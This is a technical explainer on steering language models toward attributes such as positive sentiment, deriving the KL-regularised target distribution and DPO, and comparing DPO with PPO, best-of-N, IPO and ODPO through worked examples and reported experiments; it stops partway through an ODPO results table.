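# Direct preference optimisation and sampling-based control as ways to steer a language model toward an attribute

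## What steering toward an attribute means and how it is measured

Steering a language model toward an attribute means changing its output so that more of it has some chosen property, such as positive sentiment or freedom from toxic language. An attribute is a property of a whole text that a classifier, a second program trained to label text, can score. Engineers can steer a model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training to change its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The best-known fine-tuning method for this is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and which learns from pairs of better and worse texts. Engineers can also leave the weights alone and change how they draw text from the model, for instance by drawing several candidates and keeping the one with the best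 score. Methods of this second kind are called sampling-based control.

The two families look very different in practice, but the same formula can describe the goal of both. This makes it possible to compare how close each one gets to that goal, and with what trade-offs.

### From next words to whole texts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

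π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the response's tokens. The last factor is the probability of stopping. Suppose the prompt is "The film was" and the model assigns probability 0.2 to "a", then 0.01 to "delight", then 0.5 to stopping. The response "a delight" then has probability 0.001. A language model is therefore a probability distribution over texts. It is easy to draw a text from this distribution and to compute the probability of a given text.

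The reference model, π_ref, is the model before any steering. In sentiment tests it is typically GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, further trained on IMDb film reviews so that it writes both positive and negative reviews. The policy, π, is the model after fine-tuning. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions.

The classifier supplies the reward, r(x,y), a number for how well a text meets the attribute. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, define an attribute as anything a classifier can score as a probability between 0 and 1 for the finished text. The reward can be that probability or another score from the classifier. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use the classifier's logit for "positive", a raw score with no upper limit.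 On the log-odds scale, a common form of logit, reviews rated 99% and 99.9% positive differ by 2.3, while on the probability scale they differ by 0.009. A steering method that uses logits therefore keeps pushing toward higher scores long after the text is plainly positive.

### The shared aim

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why it is a mistake to aim only for the highest expected reward, the average over texts drawn from the policy. The best policy under that aim puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. A perfect classifier would not prevent this, because the problem comes from the aim rather than from errors in the scores.

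The standard remedy is to charge for distance from the reference model:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence, or drift, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over texts drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The weight β sets how strongly drift is penalised. At β = 0.5, an extra nat of drift lowers the objective unless it adds at least half a unit of reward. The penalty preserves variety, and Rafailov and colleagues give a second reason for it: a learned reward is accurate only on text similar to what it was fitted to.

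This problem has an exact solution, the target distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Each text keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for r and put the result into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

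E[r(x,y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy appears only in the last term, which reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals π*. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the result this way, using only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists derived it again in the 2000s, and in Dymetman's account the people fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues argue for a Bayesian reading, restated in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), in which the reference model is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and the target is the updated belief.

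### A worked example

Suppose that only three continuations of "The film was" exist.

| Continuation | Reference probability | Reward | Target at β = 0.5 | Target at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "long" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.0003 |
| "watchable" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| "a delight" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.98 |

At β = 0.5, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which sum to Z = 2.15, and dividing each product by Z gives the target. The mean reward rises from 0.25 to 0.53, and the drift is about 0.30 nats, so the objective is 0.53 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.38. Leaving the model alone would score 0.25. Always writing "a delight" would score −0.15, because it earns the full reward of 1 but drifts 2.3 nats, for a penalty of 0.5 × 2.3 = 1.15.

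At β = 0.1, the penalty on drift is small. "A delight" gets about 98% of the probability, the mean reward reaches 0.99 and the drift is about 2.2 nats. The gain in reward is a bit under three times that of the milder setting, with about seven times the drift.

Lowering β traces the reward–KL frontier, a curve showing the highest mean reward possible at each level of drift. With at most 0.30 nats of drift, no distribution over these three continuations can have a mean reward above 0.53. A real method's frontier is the highest mean reward its runs achieve at each level of drift, and it lies on or below this ideal curve.

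### Why nobody can simply compute the target

With three possible continuations, Z is a sum of three terms. But GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token responses, and computing Z would require running the classifier on each one. Z also differs for every prompt, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*.

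Z equals the average of exp(r/β) over texts drawn from the reference model, so it can be estimated from a sample. The estimate is correct on average but becomes less accurate as steering gets stronger. In the example at β = 0.1, "a delight" accounts for 98% of Z but appears in only one draw out of ten. If a text accounted for most of Z but appeared only once in a million draws, it would almost always be missing from the sample, and the estimate would then be far too low.

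The second obstacle, which remains even if Z is known, is that a model writes one token at a time, while the target assigns probabilities to finished texts. Finding the right probability for the next token would require summing over every way the text could continue. Weng and colleagues call the quantity needed the expected attribute probability, and much of the work on sampling consists of ways to approximate it.

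The ratio of two responses' target probabilities remains easy to compute because the normalising constant Z cancels, leaving only reference probabilities and rewards. DPO and many sampling methods depend on this cancellation.

Fine-tuning and sampling both approximate a target distribution that nobody can write out. Fine-tuning searches once for weights whose distribution is close to the target, and generating text afterwards takes no extra computation. Sampling leaves π_ref frozen and approximates the target again at each use. Korbak and colleagues, who draw this parallel, point out that a steered model can disappoint because the target was wrong (the classifier does not capture what people meant by "positive") or because the method approximated a good target poorly. Fine-tuning has an additional source of approximation error, since there may be no setting of the weights that reproduces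 the target.

### The measures

**Classifier score.** The simplest measure of success is the average reward over generated texts. Toxicity tests often use a stricter measure. Weng and colleagues draw 25 continuations for each prompt and score them with Perspective, a public toxicity-rating service. They report the highest score for each prompt, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. Any such score reflects the classifier's mistakes, and a method that optimises against a classifier tends to produce text that the classifier misjudges. The worst-of-25 figure also depends on how varied the continuations are, since a model that writes 25 near-copies of one mild sentence gets a lower maximum than a varied model with the same average.

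Researchers measure drift as the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. They can't compute it exactly, for the same reason they can't compute Z, so they draw texts from the policy and average the log-ratio. Amini and colleagues show how much the choice of estimator can matter. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 review model with DPO toward positive sentiment and drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. The plain average gave a drift of 6.76 nats, so a typical text from the tuned model was several hundred times likelier under that model than under the reference. With few samples, the plain average can be negative, although a true KL divergence never is. A popular variant avoids negative values, but on the same model it gave 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54 for single-sample estimates against 0.16 for the plain average. Their own estimator computes the divergence exactly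 over the vocabulary at each position, which reduced the standard deviation to 0.11.

Even a precise figure for drift does not show what changed. A model that has become more cheerful and one that has started repeating a phrase can both have drifted by two nats. Drift also adds up over tokens, so longer texts tend to show more of it. Its value depends on the direction of measurement. At β = 0.1 in the example, the drift from target to reference is 2.2 nats, but the reverse is 5.2 because it gives heavy weight to texts that the steered model has nearly stopped writing. Drift is harder to measure for many sampling methods because they return a text without the probability of having produced it. Zhao and colleagues get round this by bounding log Z from above and below, which yields estimates of the distance to the target in both directions.

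**Perplexity** is the usual proxy for fluency. A separate model, often the larger GPT2-XL, assigns a probability to each token of the generated text, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Lower values are usually taken to mean more fluent text, but repetitive text also scores low because it is easy to predict. In the comparison by Weng and colleagues, unsteered GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 25.57, which fell to 12.47 after detoxification with Quark, a fine-tuning method based on reinforcement learning. Quark's text was also less varied. Weng and colleagues treat such low values as a warning sign and consider it sensible to stay near the unsteered model's perplexity.

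**Distinct n-grams** is the number of different n-grams (runs of n tokens) in a set of continuations, divided by length. It detects repetition well, but it depends only on wording, so 25 paraphrases of one opinion can score high, and so can incoherent text.

**Entropy**, the average of −log π(y|x) over a model's own texts, measures how widely the model spreads its probability. It does not measure quality, since a model that picked tokens uniformly at random would have the highest entropy. It also does not rise or fall steadily as steering gets stronger. In the example, entropy is 0.90 nats for the reference model, rises to 1.09 at β = 0.5 as probability moves away from the reference model's most likely text, and falls to 0.10 at β = 0.1. A model can therefore drift considerably from the reference and still have the same entropy.

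### What "reward-free" means

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) divides preference-based fine-tuning into two kinds. Reward-based methods first train a reward model on preference pairs (two responses to one prompt, one of them marked better), then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to score higher on it. Reward-free methods, including DPO, train the policy directly on the pairs. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) also uses "reward-free" to mean learning from pairs "without explicit reward modeling".

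DPO treats β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the reward of a text. This reward is implicit because it is computed from the probabilities of the tuned and reference models, without a separate reward model. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) even describes the tuned policy as a by-product of training that reward.

The term "preference" applies even more loosely in attribute control, because a reward function usually generates the data. For their sentiment test, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 review openings, formed all six possible pairs from each set of four, and used a sentiment classifier to choose the better completion in each pair. They then used the same classifier as the true reward in the evaluation. Amini and colleagues built their pairs the same way, so neither experiment used human preferences.

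DPO's main advantage is that it doesn't require training a reward model, but this matters little when a good classifier already exists. It still avoids reinforcement learning. The preference pairs also contain less information than the classifier scores used to make them. A pair scored 0.51 against 0.50 looks the same in the data as one scored 0.99 against 0.01, whereas a sampling method that calls the classifier directly can use the scores themselves.

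## The case for fine-tuning: how DPO works and its first sentiment test

Positive sentiment means much the same thing in every request, so a model can learn it once. After that, the steered model generates text with the usual amount of compute for its size and without a separate classifier. Rafailov and colleagues contrast this with best-of-N, which samples N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They call it high-performing but consider it impractical even for moderate N, because every request requires N responses.

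Fine-tuning from preferences was laborious before DPO. The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), requires training a separate reward model before reinforcement learning can start. The reinforcement learning stage usually uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that repeatedly draws responses from the model being trained, scores them and makes the better ones more likely. PPO also trains a value model, a network that predicts the reward still to come. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that DPO needs neither the reward model nor the value model, and avoids generating responses during training, which is usually slow. DPO instead uses supervised learning on a fixed set of texts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives essentially the same reasons for using DPO.

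### From the target distribution to a loss

The derivation begins with the target distribution, π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

If we had the target distribution, we could therefore calculate the reward of any text from two probabilities, except for the term β log Z(x), which takes too much computation to evaluate.

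DPO combines this with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a labeller prefers response y₁ to response y₂ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time.

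The next step is to put the formula for the reward into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)))

The only unknown left is π* itself. DPO puts a trainable policy π_θ in its place, where θ stands for the weights, and searches for the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other, the loss on one pair is

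L = −log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

This is the usual loss for training a yes-or-no classifier. For each pair of texts, it needs only four log-probabilities, two from the model being trained and two from the reference model, whose values never change.

Losing Z does no harm, because two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same target distribution. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the implicit reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref), can match any reward function up to such a shift, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability. The proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution, which later critics have disputed.

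### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss shows how training changes the model:

∇L = −β × σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) × [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)]

Here r̂ is the implicit reward. Training moves the model's parameters against the gradient, so the bracket raises the probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the other. The factor σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) weights each pair by the probability that the current model assigns to the wrong ordering. At the start of training the policy is identical to the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight 0.5. The weight falls to 0.05 once the model ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 3, and it is 0.95 for a pair ranked wrongly by the same margin.

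Training therefore focuses on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the weight can make the model degenerate. This is probably because a log-probability has no lower limit, so without the weight, training keeps pushing down the probability of a rejected text just as hard even after the model has almost stopped producing it.

The three continuations of "The film was" provide a check on the algebra. At β = 0.5, the target distribution has these implicit rewards:

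| Continuation | Reference probability | Target probability | Log of target/reference | Implicit reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "long" | 0.6 | 0.28 | −0.77 | −0.38 | 0 |
| "watchable" | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| "a delight" | 0.1 | 0.34 | 1.23 | 0.62 | 1 |

Every implicit reward is lower than the true reward by β log Z, which is 0.5 × log 2.15 ≈ 0.38. The implicit rewards of "a delight" and "long" differ by 0.62 − (−0.38) = 1, the same as their true rewards.

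Training on suitable data moves the policy toward this gap. If labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, they prefer "a delight" to "long" 73% of the time, while the untrained policy's implicit rewards predict 50%. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a gradient step raises a response's probability when its true win rate exceeds the rate implied by the current model, and lowers it when the true rate is smaller. The gap between the two continuations therefore widens until it reaches 1, where the model also predicts 73%.

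Sentiment experiments usually depart from this ideal. A classifier that always picks the higher-scoring text would choose "a delight" over "long" in 100% of comparisons, but no finite gap gives a probability of 100%. The loss therefore keeps falling however wide the gap grows, even after the policy has passed the target distribution. How far the policy drifts depends on when training stops as well as on β.

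### The 2023 sentiment experiment

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on film reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a model with 774 million parameters, on IMDb reviews to obtain the reference model. The task was to write a positive continuation of a review from its first 2 to 8 tokens. They created six preference pairs for each of 25,000 openings, or 150,000 pairs in total. A classifier based on RoBERTa, a model widely used for labelling text, labelled the pairs and supplied the true reward. They chose these larger models because the default ones wrote low-quality text and gave somewhat inaccurate rewards.

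They compared five ways of fine-tuning and varied how far each one could move from the reference model:

| Method | What it trains on | Setting varied |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | The preference pairs | β = 0.05, 0.1, 1, 5 |
| PPO | A reward model fitted to the same pairs | Target KL = 3, 6, 9, 12 |
| PPO-GT | The true reward from the classifier | Target KL = 3, 6, 9, 12 |
| Unlikelihood | The pairs, raising one text's probability and lowering the other's directly | Coefficient on the lowering term = 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 |
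| Preferred-FT | The preferred completions only, by ordinary supervised training | Random seed |

The target KL is the intended amount of drift in a PPO run. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) had already used adaptive controllers with such targets to train GPT-2 to write positive IMDb reviews. For ordinary PPO, Rafailov and colleagues started the reward model from GPT-2-large, trained it for three epochs (passes through the data) and kept the version that ranked held-out pairs most accurately. They ran PPO-GT both in an off-the-shelf implementation with its library's settings and in their own implementation, with normalised rewards, further tuning and 1,024 samples per step.

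The sweep had 22 runs. After every 100 training steps, the experimenters measured the policy's mean reward under the classifier and its KL divergence from the reference model, so each run contributed a series of points to the reward–KL frontier. Measuring during training matters for DPO because its loss has no natural stopping point on labels of this kind.

DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of drift. It outperformed both PPO and PPO-GT, even though PPO-GT could use the classifier's actual scores and DPO had only the outcome of each comparison.

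The comparison with PPO-GT is the more revealing one because PPO-GT optimised the same objective as DPO using the true reward. An exact solution would have put it on the ideal frontier, but DPO did better, so PPO had not found the best policy available to it. Rafailov and colleagues suggest this is because PPO's gradient estimates can be very noisy unless the algorithm subtracts a baseline, ideally β log Z(x), and a learned estimate of that baseline can be hard to train. In DPO that term cancels. The experiment is good evidence that DPO was easier to optimise than the PPO implementations of 2023, though better PPO training might have closed the gap.

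The settings listed for the sentiment sweep include no best-of-N or other sampling-based control, so its results are not evidence that fine-tuning beats sampling. The comparison between sampling and DPO at equal drift was left to later experiments.

### Best-of-N on summaries and dialogue

The paper's other two tests do include Best-of-N, which kept the sample that scored highest under a reward model learned from the preference data. Neither test had a true reward, so GPT-4 judged the outputs.

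In the first, the models summarised Reddit posts. All the fine-tuned versions started from the same 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. DPO's best win rate was also higher than best-of-N's. At high temperatures, PPO's results could fall to the level of the unsteered GPT-J, while DPO's held up much better. Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned β, so DPO might have done better with more tuning.

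A four-point lead is small when GPT-4 is the judge. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when its instructions asked for a concise summary, but 47% when they asked only which summary better covered the important points, putting PPO ahead. GPT-4 tended to favour longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. DPO had a clearer lead on news articles, which neither model had seen in training. Its summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO's.

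The dialogue test used the open model Pythia-2.8B and 170,000 conversations in which people had marked the better of two final replies. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on the preferred replies, then used the fine-tuned model as DPO's reference model and to generate samples for best-of-N. Gains from more samples had levelled off by N = 128. With each method at its best temperature, DPO performed similarly to or better than best-of-128.

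Here fine-tuning roughly matched a strong form of sampling while generating one reply instead of 128, as its supporters promise. The test is weaker evidence about PPO. The public PPO model that Rafailov and colleagues tried did no better than unsteered Pythia, so they used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in. They also scored dialogue and summaries by win rate alone, without comparing the methods at equal drift.

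### The challenge to "DPO beats PPO"

Xu and colleagues published the main challenge to DPO in 2024. They pointed out that the loss contains only the two texts in each pair, so it places no direct limit on the probability of any other text. They proved that any policy PPO can find from a set of preference pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are not PPO solutions. In their example, the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain one pair, in which the first response beats the second. A policy that gives the third response a probability of 0.9 can still minimise the DPO loss. PPO would never produce this policy, because the KL penalty rules out any response to which the reference model gives zero probability.

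The weakness remains when every text has a non-zero probability, as is usually the case in real language models. Suppose the preference data for "The film was" compare only "a delight" with "long". A policy with probabilities of 0.045 for "long", 0.9 for "watchable" and 0.055 for "a delight" has the same implicit gap as the target distribution, 1, and so the same DPO loss. But it scores about 0.09 on the shared objective, compared with 0.38 for the target and 0.25 for the unsteered model. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that minimises the DPO loss still does so after any rearrangement of probability among texts outside the data.

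PPO has some protection because it samples from the policy during training and penalises drift on those samples. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimum, not during training. Xu and colleagues saw the effect in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, where DPO raised the probability of one response that was not in the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

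They then showed how much this matters on real data, using pairs of replies labelled for safety and helpfulness. They started with a Llama-2-7B model trained on a different dataset. After DPO, only 55.4% of its replies were safe, compared with 99.5% after PPO. The DPO figure rose to 71.8% when they first fine-tuned the model on safe replies from the preference data, and to 95.8% when they also removed pairs whose replies had the same safety label. Four rounds of iterative DPO, in which the latest model writes new replies and a reward model labels them, raised it to 99.9%, though PPO's replies were still far more helpful.

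The IMDb experiment avoided most of this trouble because its pairs came from the reference model itself, which made it close to the best case for DPO. Based on the counter-example, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) advises against DPO when the preference data cover the possible answers poorly.

Xu and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons undersold PPO. On introductory programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter code model solved 38.6% within five attempts before any reinforcement learning. Basic PPO cut this to 18.0%, so testing only that version would have made PPO look harmful. Normalising the advantages (how much better each response does than expected) brought the figure back to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

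With these changes, PPO beat DPO in every domain tested. On a standard dialogue set, GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with 28% ties. On competition programming, PPO raised the pass rate from 15.2% to 22.4%, while the model trained with DPO produced meaningless fragments and solved none of the problems.

### Where the dispute stands

Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they held the data and the starting model constant. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on five preference datasets with both DPO and PPO, and PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 benchmarks. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered more. Across 14 datasets, the average score of models trained with DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

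By 2025, researchers had shifted their focus from the loss to the source of the training texts. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO both offline, on responses generated before training began, and online, on responses drawn from the current policy at each step. They compared both with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. The table shows their results alongside those of Xu and colleagues, who used iterative DPO to train on fresh samples. Higher scores are better throughout.

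| Test | DPO on a fixed dataset | DPO on fresh samples | PPO or GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, reward-model score (Xu and colleagues) | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Competition programming, % solved (Xu and colleagues) | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |
| Mathematics, % correct (Lanchantin and colleagues) | 53.7 | 58.7 | 58.1 |
| Instruction following, % win rate (Lanchantin and colleagues) | 53.2 | 83.1 | 75.2 |

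Fresh samples helped in all four tests, and in the two from 2025 they were enough for DPO to match or beat GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that refreshing the samples once every 100 steps worked about as well on mathematics as refreshing them at every step. Much of the apparent difference between DPO and PPO therefore came from whether the samples were old or new. The exception was programming, where PPO kept a large lead.

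Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, question the claim that DPO and RLHF solve the same problem. The equivalence assumes a policy that can represent any distribution, but a real model has far fewer weights than there are possible texts. In their example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If nearly all the pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO makes the first more likely and therefore makes the second, the best response, less likely. If the three responses start out equally likely, training lowers the mean reward from its initial value of 2. This happens even with unlimited and perfectly labelled data, whereas exact RLHF can never lower the mean reward.

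Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, that the DPO loss can fall while the policy still gives the worse text a higher probability. In the running example at β = 1, the target distribution gives "long" a probability of 0.44 and "a delight" only 0.20, because the reference model favoured "long" so heavily. Yang and colleagues conclude that the equivalence fails in such cases. That seems too strong, since Z cancels at any β and the implicit reward gap here is still exactly 1. But their argument does show that learning the right reward gap does not guarantee that the model will usually write the better text.

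Papers still disagree about how DPO compares with RLHF. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) cites the 2023 paper as evidence that PPO does worse than DPO, while *Rethinking DPO* (2025) states that DPO often produces weaker models than conventional RLHF. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) offer a way to reconcile these claims in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. Their analysis assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation. Under those conditions, RLHF does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can capture the true reward but the policy cannot represent the target. DPO does at least as well as RLHF in the reverse case, because RLHF then optimises a flawed reward. When both models fall short, either method can do better.

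Their experiments were closer to the 2023 set-up than the other later tests. They used GPT-2-large again, with a harmlessness classifier as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when they gave RLHF the classifier itself and froze half of the policy's layers, but DPO won when they trained the whole policy and gave RLHF a deliberately weak reward model.

For attributes such as sentiment, the classifier defines the reward, so the reward model is perfect by construction. By this analysis, reinforcement learning should do at least as well as DPO, which would leave simplicity as DPO's main advantage. That is hard to reconcile with the results of the 2023 sweep. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's win in that sweep to a weak reward model, trained for only three epochs, but PPO-GT did not use that reward model and still lost. Poor optimisation is the obvious alternative explanation, although the 2023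 paper's own version of PPO-GT already had normalised rewards and large batches. None of these later comparisons repeated the sentiment sweep with better-tuned PPO, so the cause of PPO-GT's shortfall remains unknown.

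## How later preference losses change DPO, and what they do for sentiment

The IMDb preference pairs record which of two reviews the classifier scored higher, but not by how much. The classifier also gives the same answer every time. DPO's derivation assumes the noisier labels of the Bradley–Terry model. Some later losses repair this mismatch, while others improve control over drift or make training cheaper. It is easiest to compare most of them through the implicit reward gap of a pair:

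g = β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

DPO's loss is then −log σ(g).

### Why fixed labels widen the gap without limit

With fixed labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.00005 at 10. There are no contrary labels to bring the gap back toward the true difference in reward.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when one text always beats another, the policy that minimises the DPO loss gives the losing text a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. In the running example, DPO therefore moves toward always writing "a delight" at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.5. That optimum is no longer the target distribution for the classifier's reward, and at β = 0.5 it scores worse on the shared objective than the unsteered model.

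Human labels can cause the same problem. If 80% of people prefer one text but only one person labels the pair, the win rate in the data is either 100% or 0%. Azar and colleagues argue that this affects RLHF less because its reward model usually underfits, which keeps the rewards finite. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks that protection.

Training stops long before the limit, so β still matters. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) gives the gradient with respect to the log-ratio gap, g/β, as −βσ(−g), so a larger β makes the gradient larger at the start but also makes it fade sooner. A pair's weight, σ(−g), falls to 0.05 at a log-ratio gap of about 3 nats when β = 1 and about 30 nats when β = 0.1.

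### IPO: a gap with a fixed size

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to how DPO weights win probabilities. They write a general objective that maximises the average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) minus β times the drift, where y′ is a text from the distribution that produced the data and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, choosing Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) gives the same optimum as DPO and RLHF. This function has no upper limit, and raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 increases it by about as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91.

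Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses Ψ(q) = q. The reward of a text becomes its probability of beating a random alternative, which cannot exceed 1. The loss on one pair is

L = (g − 0.5)²/β²

Training widens the gap when it is below 0.5 and narrows it when it is above. The corresponding log-ratio gap is 1/(2β), which is 1 nat at β = 0.5 and 5 nats at β = 0.1, so β again limits drift even when the labels never vary. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also credits the squared loss with keeping the ratio of the two texts' probabilities near its value under the reference model.

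The running example shows the difference. Suppose the alternatives come from the reference model and a text ties with itself. "A delight" then wins 95% of comparisons, "watchable" 75% and "long" 30%. At β = 0.5 the optima are:

| Continuation | Reference probability | Target for the classifier's reward | DPO's limit with fixed labels | IPO's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "long" | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.35 |
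| "watchable" | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.43 |
| "a delight" | 0.1 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.22 |

IPO's optimum scores 0.36 on the shared objective, close to the target's 0.38. But the win rates depend only on how the classifier ranks the texts. If it had scored the three continuations 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, IPO would have produced the same policy. IPO therefore limits the gap but doesn't recover the lost information about how much the scores differ.

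Azar and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique if the data can include every text the reference model can write. No finite dataset includes them all, and the IPO loss, like DPO's, does not directly limit texts outside the pairs. Their experiments used small artificial choice problems rather than language models.

### ODPO: putting the scores back

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, keep DPO's loss but subtract an offset from the gap:

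L = −log σ(g − Δ), with Δ = α log(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

The method, ODPO, is the same as ordinary DPO when α = 0, and the paper's main tests use α = 1. The paper describes the offset as how far the preferred text must lead the other, but the logarithm of the score difference is negative when the scores differ by less than 1, so many pairs have a negative offset.

At the start of training, DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5, while ODPO gives a pair whose scores differ by d a weight of d/(1 + d). This is 0.01 for a difference of 0.01 and 0.67 for a difference of 2. In the sentiment test, the reward ran from 0 to 0.5 for reviews that the classifier labelled negative and from 1.5 to 2 for those it labelled positive. Two reviews with the same label therefore had a weight of at most 0.33, and two with different labels had a weight of at least 0.5. As a result, ODPO learned mainly from clear contrasts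 between positive and negative text.

Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-Large on IMDb, drew two continuations for each review opening and built preference sets of 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 pairs, compared with the 150,000 pairs Rafailov and colleagues had used. They trained models with DPO and ODPO at values of β from 0.1 to 5 and sampled twice from each, which gave 28 points per method. They then pooled the points, kept those that no other point beat on both reward and drift, and counted how many came from ODPO. They ran a similar test for toxicity with GPT-Neo-2.7B, using prompts they chose as likely to elicit toxic text.

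| Attribute | Preference pairs | Share of frontier points from ODPO |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 5,000 | 100% |
| Positive sentiment | 7,500 | 66% |
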